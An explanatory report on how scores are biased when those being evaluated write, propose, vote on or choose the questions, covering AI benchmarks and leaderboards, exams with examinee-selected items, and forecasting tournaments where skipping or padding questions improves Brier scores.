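# When the people being evaluated help choose the evaluation questions

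## How the choice of questions changes a score

An examiner asks a sample of the possible questions on a subject, perhaps fifty out of thousands, and uses the share of right answers to estimate how the candidate would do on the rest. Usually someone with no stake in the result picks the questions. But in some exams, forecasting tournaments, software competitions and evaluations of AI systems, the people or companies being tested write, propose or vote on the questions, so their scores depend partly on what they chose.

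Terms vary by field, so this report uses the following definitions. The evaluated party is the person, team, company or AI model whose skill or safety the test should measure. An item is one question, task or problem instance. The item pool is all the items that could have gone into the test, and an item's inclusion probability is its chance of being chosen for the test. A self-supplied item is one that a party writes or proposes and then answers for a score. The selection effect is the difference between a party's score on the chosen items and the score it would get on the whole pool.

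Two contestants, A and B, each know half of a subject. A answers 80% of the items on topic X correctly and 20% of those on topic Y, and B does the reverse. The pool holds 50 items on each topic. On a 50-item test with equal numbers of both, each contestant expects to score 50%. If A chooses the test items and includes 40 on X and 10 on Y, A expects 32 right answers on X and 2 on Y, for a score of 68%. B expects 8 on each topic, for a score of 32%. Someone checking the test question by question would find nothing wrong, because every item is fair and the examiner marks every answer correctly.

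### The general rule

Write π for an item's inclusion probability and s for the party's expected score on that item. On a test of fixed length, the expected number of marks is the sum of π × s over the pool, and the number of items is the sum of π. The expected score is the first sum divided by the second. Because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, this comes to:

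expected score on the chosen items = average of s + Cov(π, s) / average of π

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is the average, over all items in the pool, of π's difference from its average times s's difference from its average. In the example, π is 0.8 for X items and 0.2 for Y items, with an average of 0.5, and A's values of s are the same. The product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for each X item and −0.3 × −0.3 = 0.09 for each Y item, so the covariance is 0.09 and A's expected score is 0.50 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. For B, the two differences have opposite signs, so the covariance is −0.09 and the expected score is 0.32. The term after the plus sign is the selection effect, which adds 18 points for A and subtracts 18 for B.

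Survey statisticians have long used the same expression, because people deciding whether to fill in a questionnaire are like items that may or may not get into a test. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives the bias of a self-selected sample as the correlation between response probability and the quantity of interest, times their standard deviations, divided by the average probability. This formula is approximate because the number of people who respond is random. The bias is zero if all the probabilities are equal or if they are unrelated to the quantity. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give a formula that needs no probabilities when the set has already been chosen. They show that the error of the average is exactly the covariance between being in the set and the value, divided by the share of the pool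 in the set.

A longer test does not correct the score. Suppose A writes 5,000 items instead of 50 and keeps the same four-to-one mix. The expected score stays at 68%, while its standard error falls from nearly 6 points to about half a point, so the wrong figure looks more precise. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes the statistician Meng: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Bethlehem gives the example of a 2006 Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of some 12.8 million adults chose to complete. Its worst possible bias is more than ten times that of a random sample in which 60% respond.

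Worst cases are rare, though. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes two versions of a Pew survey, with response rates of 25% and 50%, that gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 77 of 84 comparisons. It also describes surveys of volunteering, where volunteers are more likely to respond, so surveys with lower response rates usually overstate volunteering more, and the usual demographic adjustments cannot remove the bias. But across 59 specialised studies it cites, the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the size of the bias. By the same reasoning, the share of items a party supplied does not show how large its selection effect is, because a party could write half the test without regard to its own strengths and gain nothing.

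In tests of AI systems, the full pool of questions often exists only as a concept. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use as a proxy for an ability such as mathematical reasoning. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and described the items in each as in effect a sample from a much larger conceptual set. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their items, and 43.3% included items that their makers wrote by hand. So for most benchmarks, nobody knows π or can work out the selection effect from the published score alone.

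### When a ranking moves

Choosing easy items raises everyone's score. If A had picked the easiest questions in both topics, A and B might each have gained ten points, and their order would have stayed the same. A comparison depends on d, the difference between A's and B's expected scores on an item. By the same rule, the expected gap on the chosen items is the average of d, plus Cov(π, d) divided by the average of π. In the example, d is +0.6 on X and −0.6 on Y, the covariance is 0.18, and the gap goes from 0 to 36 points. If π is uncorrelated with d, the expected gap stays the same, however uneven the mix of questions.

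A correlation with d can also reverse a real lead. If B instead scored 90% on Y items and 30% on X items, B would lead A by 60% to 50% over the whole pool. But on A's test of 40 X and 10 Y items, B's expected score would be 42%, while A's would still be 68%.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared 1,348 language models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small Phi-3 variant and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got nearly the same number of items right, 3,253 and 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. Phi scored 92.0% on questions about the order of adjectives and DeepSeek scored 56.0%, while on geometric shapes Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. At those rates, a test of 40 adjective items and 10 shape items would give Phi 78% and DeepSeek 56%.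 With 10 adjective items and 40 shape items, Phi would get 36% and DeepSeek would still get 56%.

Models can also differ in how they handle features of a question other than its topic. In a logic task called Web of Lies, Luo and colleagues found one model that answered all 122 items correctly where the right answer was "Yes", and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another model did the reverse. Someone who tended to write questions whose answer is "Yes" would have given the first model a much higher score than the second, probably without noticing the tendency.

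The choice of whole tasks can affect a score just as the choice of single items can. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the ranking of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of these rankings. Nobody had chosen the sets to favour a model, so the result shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the ranking, but not that anyone has used it to help a model.

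### Ways to influence the items

Writing the items gives a party the most control, since an item that nobody writes cannot appear on the test. Proposing items gives less control, because somebody else picks from the proposals. If an organiser takes half the test from A's four-to-one list and draws the other half evenly from the pool, 65% of the items are on X, and A's expected score is 59% to B's 41%. If A and B each fill half the test, their preferences cancel and both expected scores return to 50%. This does not help a third contestant whose strength is in a topic Z that neither of them proposed.

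When parties choose which items to answer, each in effect takes a different test. If A answers 40 X items and 10 Y items, and B does the reverse, both score 68%. They are still tied, but both scores are too high. This assumes that people choose well, which Wainer and Thissen (1994) doubted in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*. They concluded that choice does not bring out examinees' best performance, and is fair only if examiners can put the items on a common scale of difficulty.

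Voting lets many parties help choose the questions, and π then reflects the preferences of the largest bloc. If seven out of ten voters are strong in X and each votes for the questions that suit them, the other three will also be tested on X.

Filtering by results means running a model on the candidate items and keeping or dropping each one based on the model's answer rather than the item's topic. Adversarial filtering keeps only the items that one or more chosen models answer incorrectly. Filtering the pool of 100 against A removes the roughly 40 X items and 10 Y items that A got right, leaving about 10 X items and 40 Y items. If A repeats the same answers, it scores zero on the remaining items. B scores about 68%, provided that within each topic B's successes are independent of A's. The two models still score equally on the whole pool. A developer who discards as "faulty" the items that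 its own model fails raises that model's score.

### Selecting items and seeing them

A party may also see the items before the test. This is a different fault from selection, though people often treat it as one more kind. Selection changes only π, since A learns nothing about topic Y by avoiding it, while seeing the items early changes only s. If A sees an even test of 25 X items and 25 Y items a week early and learns the answers to 11 of the Y items, A's expected score rises to 67.6%, almost what A got by choosing the topics.

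The two problems also need different fixes. Keeping the paper secret until the day of the test stops A from memorising it but doesn't correct a four-to-one mix of topics. Counting each topic as half the grade brings A's score on the self-written test back to 50%, the average of 80% and 20%. It doesn't change A's score on the memorised test, because the topics there were already balanced and the problem was A's memorised answers to the Y items.

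The two faults tend to occur together, since whoever writes a question has also seen it. The 68% figure at the start doesn't account for this. A contestant who writes fifty questions and then answers them should get nearly all of them right. Exam studies often have both faults too. *Question-writing as a learning tool for students* (Jobs, Twesten and colleagues, 2013) describes German medical exams in which lecturers drew questions from a pool that students had written and every student could read. Writing questions may also teach the writer about the topic, as *Randomized study showing the benefit of medical study writing multiple choice questions* (Herrero, Lucena and Quiroga, 2019) suggests. The part of a higher score that comes from this learning is not a distortion.

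### No bad faith needed

None of this requires cheating. A may have put 40 X items in the test simply because X came to mind. People write about what they know, and they would struggle to write a hard, correct question about anything else.

Question writers also leave recognizable patterns in their questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports experiments in which models predicted, from a question alone, which worker had written it. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect recognition. On another dataset, MNLI, they scored below 0.5. This is evidence that who writes the questions affects them, more in some datasets than in others. The results don't show whether the writers would have scored better on their own questions.

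LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, see two models' replies side by side and vote for one. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models from 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. Presumably many of the users were programmers with a problem to solve, and they had no plan to favour any model. The mix of prompts still affects the rankings. For example, minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

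Researchers who test their own methods are closer to A's position. Dehghani and colleagues point out that fields such as recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, have no agreed set of benchmarks, so researchers have more freedom to pick their own. They can then, perhaps inadvertently, "make their own luck" by fitting the test to the method.

Readers of a result may not correct for how the questions were chosen. In the quiz game that Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz devised in 1977, one person asks questions and another answers them, and contestants tend to think the questioner is cleverer, although the roles are arbitrary. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, replicated this in Australia but suspected that the contestants were partly being modest. Modesty explains the effect less well when onlookers do the rating.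 Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias*, ran an experiment with 100 students that varied both where the questions came from and how many the contestant got right. The effect disappeared when the questions were supplied and the contestant answered six correctly. Because both conditions were needed, the experiment does not show that knowing where the questions came from is enough to correct people's judgments.

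### Who knows which questions matter

There is a serious case for letting the evaluated party help choose the questions, because it often knows the subject best. A specialist can tell which problems come up at work and which appear only in textbooks, and the developer of an AI model has usually seen it fail in ways that no outsider would think to test. Outsiders also choose badly. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its question writers chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so the score is a poor guide to arithmetic with larger numbers.

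The formula does not settle this, because it takes the pool as given. If topic Y is obsolete and four fifths of the real work is X, then 68% is A's true score and the even test is misleading. A dispute about who picks the questions can therefore be a dispute about what the pool should contain. On LMArena, none of the eight Claude models in Jung and colleagues' data made the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for data processing and analysis, which is a small part of what users ask about. If their developer, Anthropic, complained that the leaderboard gives careful data work too little weight, it might well be right. It would also benefit from a higher weight, and the scores cannot show which reason led it to complain.

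Jung and colleagues would let whoever has to use the result decide how much each question counts. They imagine a team that builds a tutoring product and ranks about ten of its own models, dropping the software prompts and giving extra weight to explanations suited to teenagers. The team is choosing the questions for its own models, but this does no harm because it has no reason to want one variant to beat another. That would change if it published the same ranking with a rival's model included.

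The people who know what a test should cover don't also have to choose its questions. Before anyone writes a question, A can argue openly that X deserves four fifths of the test, and B can argue back. Someone with no stake in the result can then write the questions, an arrangement called held-out authorship. This uses A's expertise without letting A influence which X questions appear.

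## Exams in which students choose their questions

Examiners have let candidates choose their questions since at least 1858, when an Oxford exam paper included more questions than candidates had to answer. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, gives later examples from the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects. An early version of the chemistry exam asked for three answers out of five, and the history exams offer a choice of essay topics. The usual reason is fairness. One class may have spent a month on the civil war and another on the civil rights movement. If the exam tests general skill in historical argument, a choice of questions lets each student show that skill on a familiar topic. This reason doesn't apply when candidates need every skill being tested, as when trainee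 doctors must be able to both stitch a wound and draw blood.

Exams with a choice of questions give the clearest evidence of how choosing affects scores. Measuring the effect requires the answers students would have given to the questions they skipped. Researchers can get these by asking students which question they would rather answer and then making them answer everything. This is harder with forecasters who skip questions, because it is too late to ask for a forecast once the event has happened.

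### Choosing one and answering all

*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) reports an experiment on question choice with students who took AP chemistry. The students marked which question they preferred in each of three pairs and then answered all 20 multiple-choice questions on the test. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) gives the number of students as 225, citing a 1995 article on the experiment. A catalogue summary of the 1993 report gives 213.

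In one pair, item 12 was much harder than item 11, and only 20% of the students preferred it. Those students did far better on item 11, which they would have skipped. The students who preferred item 11 outperformed them on both items.

In a real exam, the students who picked item 12 would have lost marks both because they knew less chemistry and because they picked the wrong question. Choosing gained Contestant A 18 points in the earlier example, but for these students the selection effect was negative. Their scores would have mixed knowledge of chemistry with skill at choosing questions, and an examiner who saw only the answers to item 12 could not have separated the two.

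The experiment doesn't show why the students chose badly. As Patterson points out, they may have misjudged the questions or themselves, or they may have chosen for some reason other than marks. They also had to answer both questions whichever they chose, so they had less reason to think hard about the choice than in a real exam.

Most students choose the question they answer better. Patterson describes a 1997 study by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang in which students picked one of two essay topics and then wrote on both. Between 61% and 92% of them, depending on which topic they preferred, got their higher mark on that topic. However, Bauerlein (2012), in a review of Wainer's book *Uneducated Guesses*, repeats its account of a study in which students wrote worse essays on the topics they liked better.

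The average benefit also seems small. Patterson reviews an experiment by Powers and Bennett in the Graduate Record Examinations, a test for admission to American graduate schools. People who chose a prompt scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than people given no choice. Gabrielson, Gordon and Engelhard found no gain among Georgia high-school students writing persuasive essays.

A small average gain can still distort a ranking if some students gain and others lose. Liu and Wang, in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, repeated the chemistry design with 513 students aged about 14 and seven pairs of mathematics questions. The benefit of choosing rose with mathematical ability. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, found that more able candidates also generally chose better in a college entrance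 exam. In both cases, choice would have widened the gap between strong and weak students. But Patterson also cites work by Fitzpatrick and Yen on younger children. In grades 3 and 5, the children who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores, and in grade 8 there was no clear pattern. So an examiner can't assume that strong students will choose the easy questions, and a correction that suits one exam may be wrong for another.

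### When the scores are still valid

Examiners can try to correct for choice by giving more credit for harder questions. To do that they need a model of how ability and difficulty together produce right answers. The simplest common one is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the student's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A student with θ = 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with b = −1 and a 27% chance with b = 1. A student with θ = 1.5 has a 62% chance on the harder item. If the weaker student picks the easy item and the better student picks the hard one, the weaker student can expect the higher mark. An examiner who knows both values of b can correct for this.

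The difficulty is that b has to come from students' answers, and only the students who chose an item have answered it. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when the standard methods of estimation remain valid. Write R for the record of which items each student answered, O for the answers they gave, and M for the answers they would have given to the items they skipped. Except in extraordinary circumstances, two conditions must hold:

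1. P(R | O, M, θ, b) = P(R | O, θ, b)
2. P(R | O, θ, b) = P(R | O)

The first condition, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that students can't tell which items they would get right, beyond what their ability, the items' difficulties and their other answers already show. A student who skips a question on acids because she knows she would get it wrong breaks this condition. The second condition is that, among students who gave the same answers, more able students are no more likely than others to choose easier or harder items. This condition fails if strong students notice which question is easier while weak students pick at random. Both conditions resemble the earlier rule that selection does no harm when it is unrelated to the score.

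An ordinary exam can't show whether the first condition holds, because it doesn't collect M. This is why Thissen and colleagues called such assumptions untestable in their title. Their experiment did collect M, and Pena and colleagues report that the condition failed.

Bradlow and Thomas also simulated 5,000 examinees taking a 200-item test. Fifty items were compulsory, and examinees chose one item from each of 75 pairs. When the choices broke the first condition, the Rasch model underestimated the difficulty of the paired items, because the people who answered an item were disproportionately those who could get it right. The model also underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory items, though less severely.

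When the choices broke the second condition, hard items looked harder than they were and easy items looked easier. In this version of the simulation, examinees of above-average ability took the easier item 95% of the time, and the rest took the harder item 95% of the time. Weak examinees therefore gave most of the wrong answers on hard items. Patterson objects that this is unrealistic, because weak students are more likely to fail to recognize the harder item than to seek it out. The chemistry result supports the objection, since only a fifth of those students preferred the harder item. The simulation is good evidence that these errors can occur, but it doesn't show how large they are in real exams. Bradlow and Thomas themselves said very little was known about that.

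### "Only possible when it is unnecessary"

Thissen and colleagues concluded from their experiment that "allowing choice while having fair tests is only possible when it is unnecessary." If students' choices are unrelated to how well they would do on each question, an examiner can estimate the difficulties and put everyone on the same scale, but assigning the questions at random would have worked just as well. If the choices depend on what students know, choosing affects the marks, but the examiner can't work out how much to correct them without the answers students would have given to the questions they skipped. Even a perfect correction would remove whatever a student had gained by finding an easier question.

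This is convincing if the point of choice is to get higher marks. But choice may also motivate students, and it lets teachers spend longer on the topics they know best. Those benefits could remain even if the scores were corrected. Wainer and Thissen also make an exception for exams where students choose for reasons unrelated to what the exam tests. An exam in historical argument might qualify if knowing more about a war didn't help students argue about it, but that is a lot to assume. The questions would still need to be equally hard, or the examiners would have to adjust for the difference. In *Problem Choice by Test Takers*, Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998) studied an Oregon state test on which students answered one of two long problems. Scores differed according to which problem students chose, and the researchers wanted some adjustment before anyone used the results for high-stakes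 decisions.

The conclusion is also too strong in one respect, because examiners can get the missing answers from other people. Wainer and Thissen accept that an exam can offer choice if examiners also collect answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated examinees. This avoids the problem, though it takes extra work and the sample has to resemble the real candidates.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

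Statisticians have since looked for corrections that rely less on such a sample. Wang and colleagues gave each student a second number, γ, for the effect of choosing, so that θ − b in the Rasch model becomes θ + γ − b. In their simulations, the new model fitted better than the standard ones even when students chose in a way that it did not describe. But according to Pena and colleagues, Wang's team accepted that neither model gives valid results if the choices break either of Bradlow and Thomas's conditions in the ways those two described. Also, if a student answers only chosen items, θ and γ always appear as a sum, so no one can tell from that student's answers how much of the sum is ability.

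The data from the 513 mathematics students allowed a more direct check of the models. Liu and Wang had all the students' answers, so they could treat the answers to the unchosen items as missing, fit the models to the rest and compare the results with estimates from the complete data. The models with a choice effect came closer to those estimates than the standard models did. The mathematics test included two compulsory questions.

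Liu and Wang (2017) take another approach in *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*. They model which combination of items each student picks, which is practical when students choose between a few alternatives. But there are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 items out of 50. Pena and colleagues calculated that, with two parameters for each combination and ten examinees for each parameter, the model would need more than 940 trillion examinees.

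A third method uses a property of the Rasch model. If a student gets exactly one of two items right, the chance that it was the first depends only on the two items' difficulties, because the student's ability, θ, cancels out. Liu and Wang (2017), in *Parameter estimation in Rasch Models for examinee-selected items*, used methods based on this property to estimate difficulties, and in simulations these did better than traditional estimation. The methods depend on the Rasch model fitting the data. Liu, Qiu and Wang (2019), in *Item Response Theory Modeling for Examinee-selected Items with Rater Effect*, found the same limit when they adapted the methods to answers marked by people.

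Pena and colleagues' own model uses the pattern of choices to help estimate difficulty. They link any two items that the same student chose and count the links across all students. An item with many links to other popular items is probably easy. They tested this on 1,000 simulated examinees who each chose 20 of 50 items and were between 1.5 and 30 times as likely to choose an item that suited them. The largest error in any item's estimated difficulty was 1.33 with the ordinary Rasch model and 0.71 with theirs, on a scale where the difficulties have a standard deviation of about 1. When examinees were only 1.5 or 2 times as likely to choose an item that suited them, the Rasch model did nearly as well as it did with random choices, so a mild tendency to choose well may not require a special model.

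When the simulated examinees chose items that they would get right, even the new model underestimated the difficulty of every item. The researchers corrected this with two compulsory items, and said that items of known difficulty would also work. So their method still needs some answers that don't depend on choice, though far fewer than a full trial of the exam would provide. They did not simulate a group that tends to choose the questions it would do worse on, like the chemistry students who preferred item 12. Even when the difficulties are known, a strong student who picks only easy questions gives an examiner little evidence of how strong they are.

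With essays, it can also be hard to tell why average marks differ between topics, even when students answer every question. Allen, Holland and Thayer (2005), in *Measuring the Benefits of Examinee-Selected Questions*, reanalysed the essays from Bridgeman's experiment and attributed such differences either to courses having covered some topics better than others or to markers having applied different standards. Patterson replies that some topics may have been harder. The explanation matters because an examiner should adjust for harsh marking or a hard topic, but not for uneven teaching, which the choice of topics was meant to allow for.

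### Scoring the choice

Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, proposed using students' choice of questions as evidence instead of correcting for it. If strong and weak students pick different questions, an examiner can learn something about a student from the choice alone. They reported that this may be as reliable as marking the test traditionally, and it is much cheaper. They also advised examiners to encourage students to record their choice before they start, so that examiners have some information even about students who then write nothing. Satzer (2012), in another review of *Uneducated Guesses*, says that in some cases one can virtually predict the score from the choice.

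This is less surprising than it sounds, because examiners may not have learned much from the written answers either. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) found in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* that the written sections of the AP chemistry and United States history exams added little information to the multiple-choice sections.

Scoring the choice would also make students' scores formally comparable. If choosing is part of the test, then "everyone has received the same form and no equating is necessary," as Patterson quotes from the 1995 article on the chemistry experiment. But this approach would be hard to sustain in a real exam, because students would soon learn which questions earned credit and pick those, whether or not they could answer them. A student who chose item 12 and got it right could also fairly ask why that choice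 should count against them.

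## Forecasting tournaments in which forecasters pick or propose questions

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, such as whether a government will fall by December, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Most tournaments list more questions than one person can research, so forecasters choose which to answer. Some tournaments also let them propose questions. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are posted, so proposing one gives a forecaster less of an advantage than writing an exam question would give a student. The size of that advantage depends largely on the scoring.

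The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(f − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. On a single question, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster's overall score is usually the average over the questions they answered.

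A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But calibration can reward uninformative forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others is worse calibrated but much more useful. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

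### When it pays to skip a question

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has probability p, and answers p. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If an event has probability p, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so uncertain questions lead to poor expected scores. If a forecaster's average so far is B, a new question makes it worse whenever its score is higher than B. A forecaster who wants a low average should skip every question where p(1 − p) is greater than B. If B is 0.16, these are the questions with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

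Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove this result in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In an earlier blog post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), they gave a different threshold, advising a forecaster with a score of b² to skip questions with probabilities between b and 1 − b. For a score of 0.16, b is 0.4, so the forecaster would skip only questions with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

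The 2021 threshold is the right one. If p is 0.3, the forecaster expects a score of 0.21, which is worse than 0.16, but under the 2020 rule they wouldn't skip the question. The 2021 paper also proves that inside the 2020 rule's narrower range, answering makes the average worse whatever happens. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores 0.2025 at best. A forecast of 30% is outside that range and scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen, so it could improve the average.

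Skipping some questions also gives forecasters a reason to skip more. Take a pool of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A perfect forecaster who answers all of them expects an average score of 0.167. One who answers only those below 0.2 or above 0.8 expects 0.087, with no more skill. Once the average is 0.087, the forecaster can lower it further by skipping everything between about 0.10 and 0.90, and so on until only near-certainties remain. Requiring a minimum number of answers limits this. According to the 2020 post, forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open can earn the title of superforecaster only if they are in the top 2% and have made more than 100 predictions.

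A forecaster doesn't need to know the exact probabilities to benefit from choosing questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance, and 50 questions close to coin tosses. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. Someone with no skill, who answers 5% on the rare events and skips the coin tosses, can expect to beat both of these skilled forecasters with an average of 0.0475.

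Sempere and Lawsen quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to aspiring superforecasters: "Focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off." This is a sensible way to spend time, but it leaves fewer forecasts on the hard questions, which may be the ones an organiser most needs answered. The proofs show that the incentive exists, but not how many forecasters act on it.

### Questions that forecasters write for themselves

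Forecasters can improve their calibration even more easily by choosing questions, particularly if they also write them. In *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, Soares describes feeling this temptation while keeping a personal book of predictions. If only half of the events labelled 80% have happened, the quickest way to fix the record is to label something more than 90% likely as 80%.

Suppose 5 of a forecaster's 10 predictions at 80% came true. The forecaster adds 15 predictions that are sure to come true, such as that the sun will rise, and labels them 80% as well. Now 20 of the 25 have come true, which is perfect calibration. The padding also improves the forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.34 to 0.16. Honest labels would have improved it further, to 0.136, because each added prediction scores 0.04 at 80% and would have scored 0 at 100%.

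Lists of predictions that people publish each year have the same weakness, because the author of each list chooses the events on it. The blogger Scott Alexander published such lists, and Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) traces a public forecasting contest back to them. Good calibration on a list shows only that the probabilities were about right for those events. Even if the author never pads the list, readers can't tell how the author would have done on someone else's questions.

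### Scoring against the crowd

Some platforms compare each forecaster with the other participants. The relative Brier score is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's, so a negative number is good. If the true probability is p, the forecaster answers p and the crowd's forecast is c, the forecaster's expected advantage is

[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] − p(1 − p) = (c − p)²

The difficulty of a question no longer matters, so a coin toss is as good a choice as a near-certainty. Only the gap between the crowd's forecast and the true probability matters, which gives forecasters an incentive to choose questions where the crowd looks wrong.

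Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average. For a forecaster whose average advantage is 0.05, a new question raises that average only if (c − p)² is greater than 0.05, so the crowd must be wrong by more than 22 percentage points. If the crowd says 5% and the forecaster is certain the event won't happen, the gain is only 0.0025, and the forecaster does better to skip the question.

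Sempere and Lawsen point out that this may not be bad, because it could direct forecasters to the questions where they are most useful. But the resulting average mostly measures how well someone spots the crowd's mistakes, and is less informative about how they would do on questions someone else chose.

Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions, since any expected gain increases the total. Forecasters instead have an incentive to answer every question, even if they only copy the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen give the forecasting platform CSET-Foretell as an example. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, similarly used a points system that rewarded people for making many predictions. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster there, thought that a new user who copied the community's median forecast without thinking could reach the top 100 within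 a few months.

### Filling in the skipped questions

The 2020 post suggests a way to keep the average without rewarding people for skipping. The platform gives anyone who skips a question the group's median forecast, c, and then averages over all the questions. For someone who knows the true probability, p, answering improves the expected score by (c − p)² compared with skipping, so it never makes it worse. If p is 0.5 and the median is 0.6, skipping gives an expected score of 0.26 and answering gives 0.25. Under a plain average, a forecaster with an average score of 0.16 would have skipped the question.

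The filled-in average still isn't the score a forecaster would have earned on the whole pool. Someone who answers nothing gets the median's score, which is hard to beat. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site's community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, has ranked in the top 10 on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. So this method gives forecasters who are better than the crowd a reason to answer hard questions, but those who are worse can hide it by skipping. According to the 2020 post, the method also doesn't reward the people who forecast first. The post's simpler suggestion is to make everyone answer every question, which is practical only if the list is short.

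Metaculus treats skipped questions less generously in its tournaments for bots, AI programs that forecast automatically. It ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each bot with the others on a question so that zero is average. A skipped question adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as an average performance. In spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average in the top ten, at 18.3 points per question, but finished fifth because it had answered only about 228 of the 297 questions.

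### Do forecasters choose well?

Forecasters can benefit from choosing questions only if they can tell which ones suit them. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments to test whether a tournament could assign questions to forecasters, rather than letting them choose, without making the forecasts worse (*Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*). They recruited novices online, paid them $8 each and offered the most accurate 10% a share of $500. The 25 questions covered topics such as the price of gold and civilian deaths in Syria.

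In the first experiment, 307 people ranked the questions by how much they wanted to answer them, then forecast their own top three. The researchers told some of them that these were their chosen questions and told the rest that a computer had assigned the questions at random. The two groups were about equally accurate, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.64). Because everyone got their preferred questions, the experiment tests whether people try harder when they think they have a choice, not whether choosing leads to better scores.

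The second experiment did vary how much choice people had. The researchers gave each of 270 people a random menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 questions and had them forecast three, so people with the smallest menu had no choice. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.71) and showed no trend as the menus grew (p = 0.44). People who chose from 25 questions rated their prior knowledge of their topics higher, at 2.12 on average compared with 1.55 for people with no choice. So they seem to have picked topics they knew more about, but this didn't noticeably improve their accuracy.

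Widmer and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what they are good at predicting. They contrast their result with a 2018 study by Bennett and colleagues, in which crowds that chose their own general-knowledge questions answered more accurately than crowds that were assigned questions. The results may differ because people can tell which facts they remember but not which events they can predict.

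The experiment is weak evidence that choice is harmless in a real tournament. It could have missed a small effect, and each person made only three forecasts in a session of about an hour. As with exams, some people may have gained from choice while others lost, leaving no average gain. Experienced forecasters may also choose differently. They can follow the skipping rule without knowing their own strengths, because they only need to recognize when a question is close to a coin toss.

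### A contest with questions from the public

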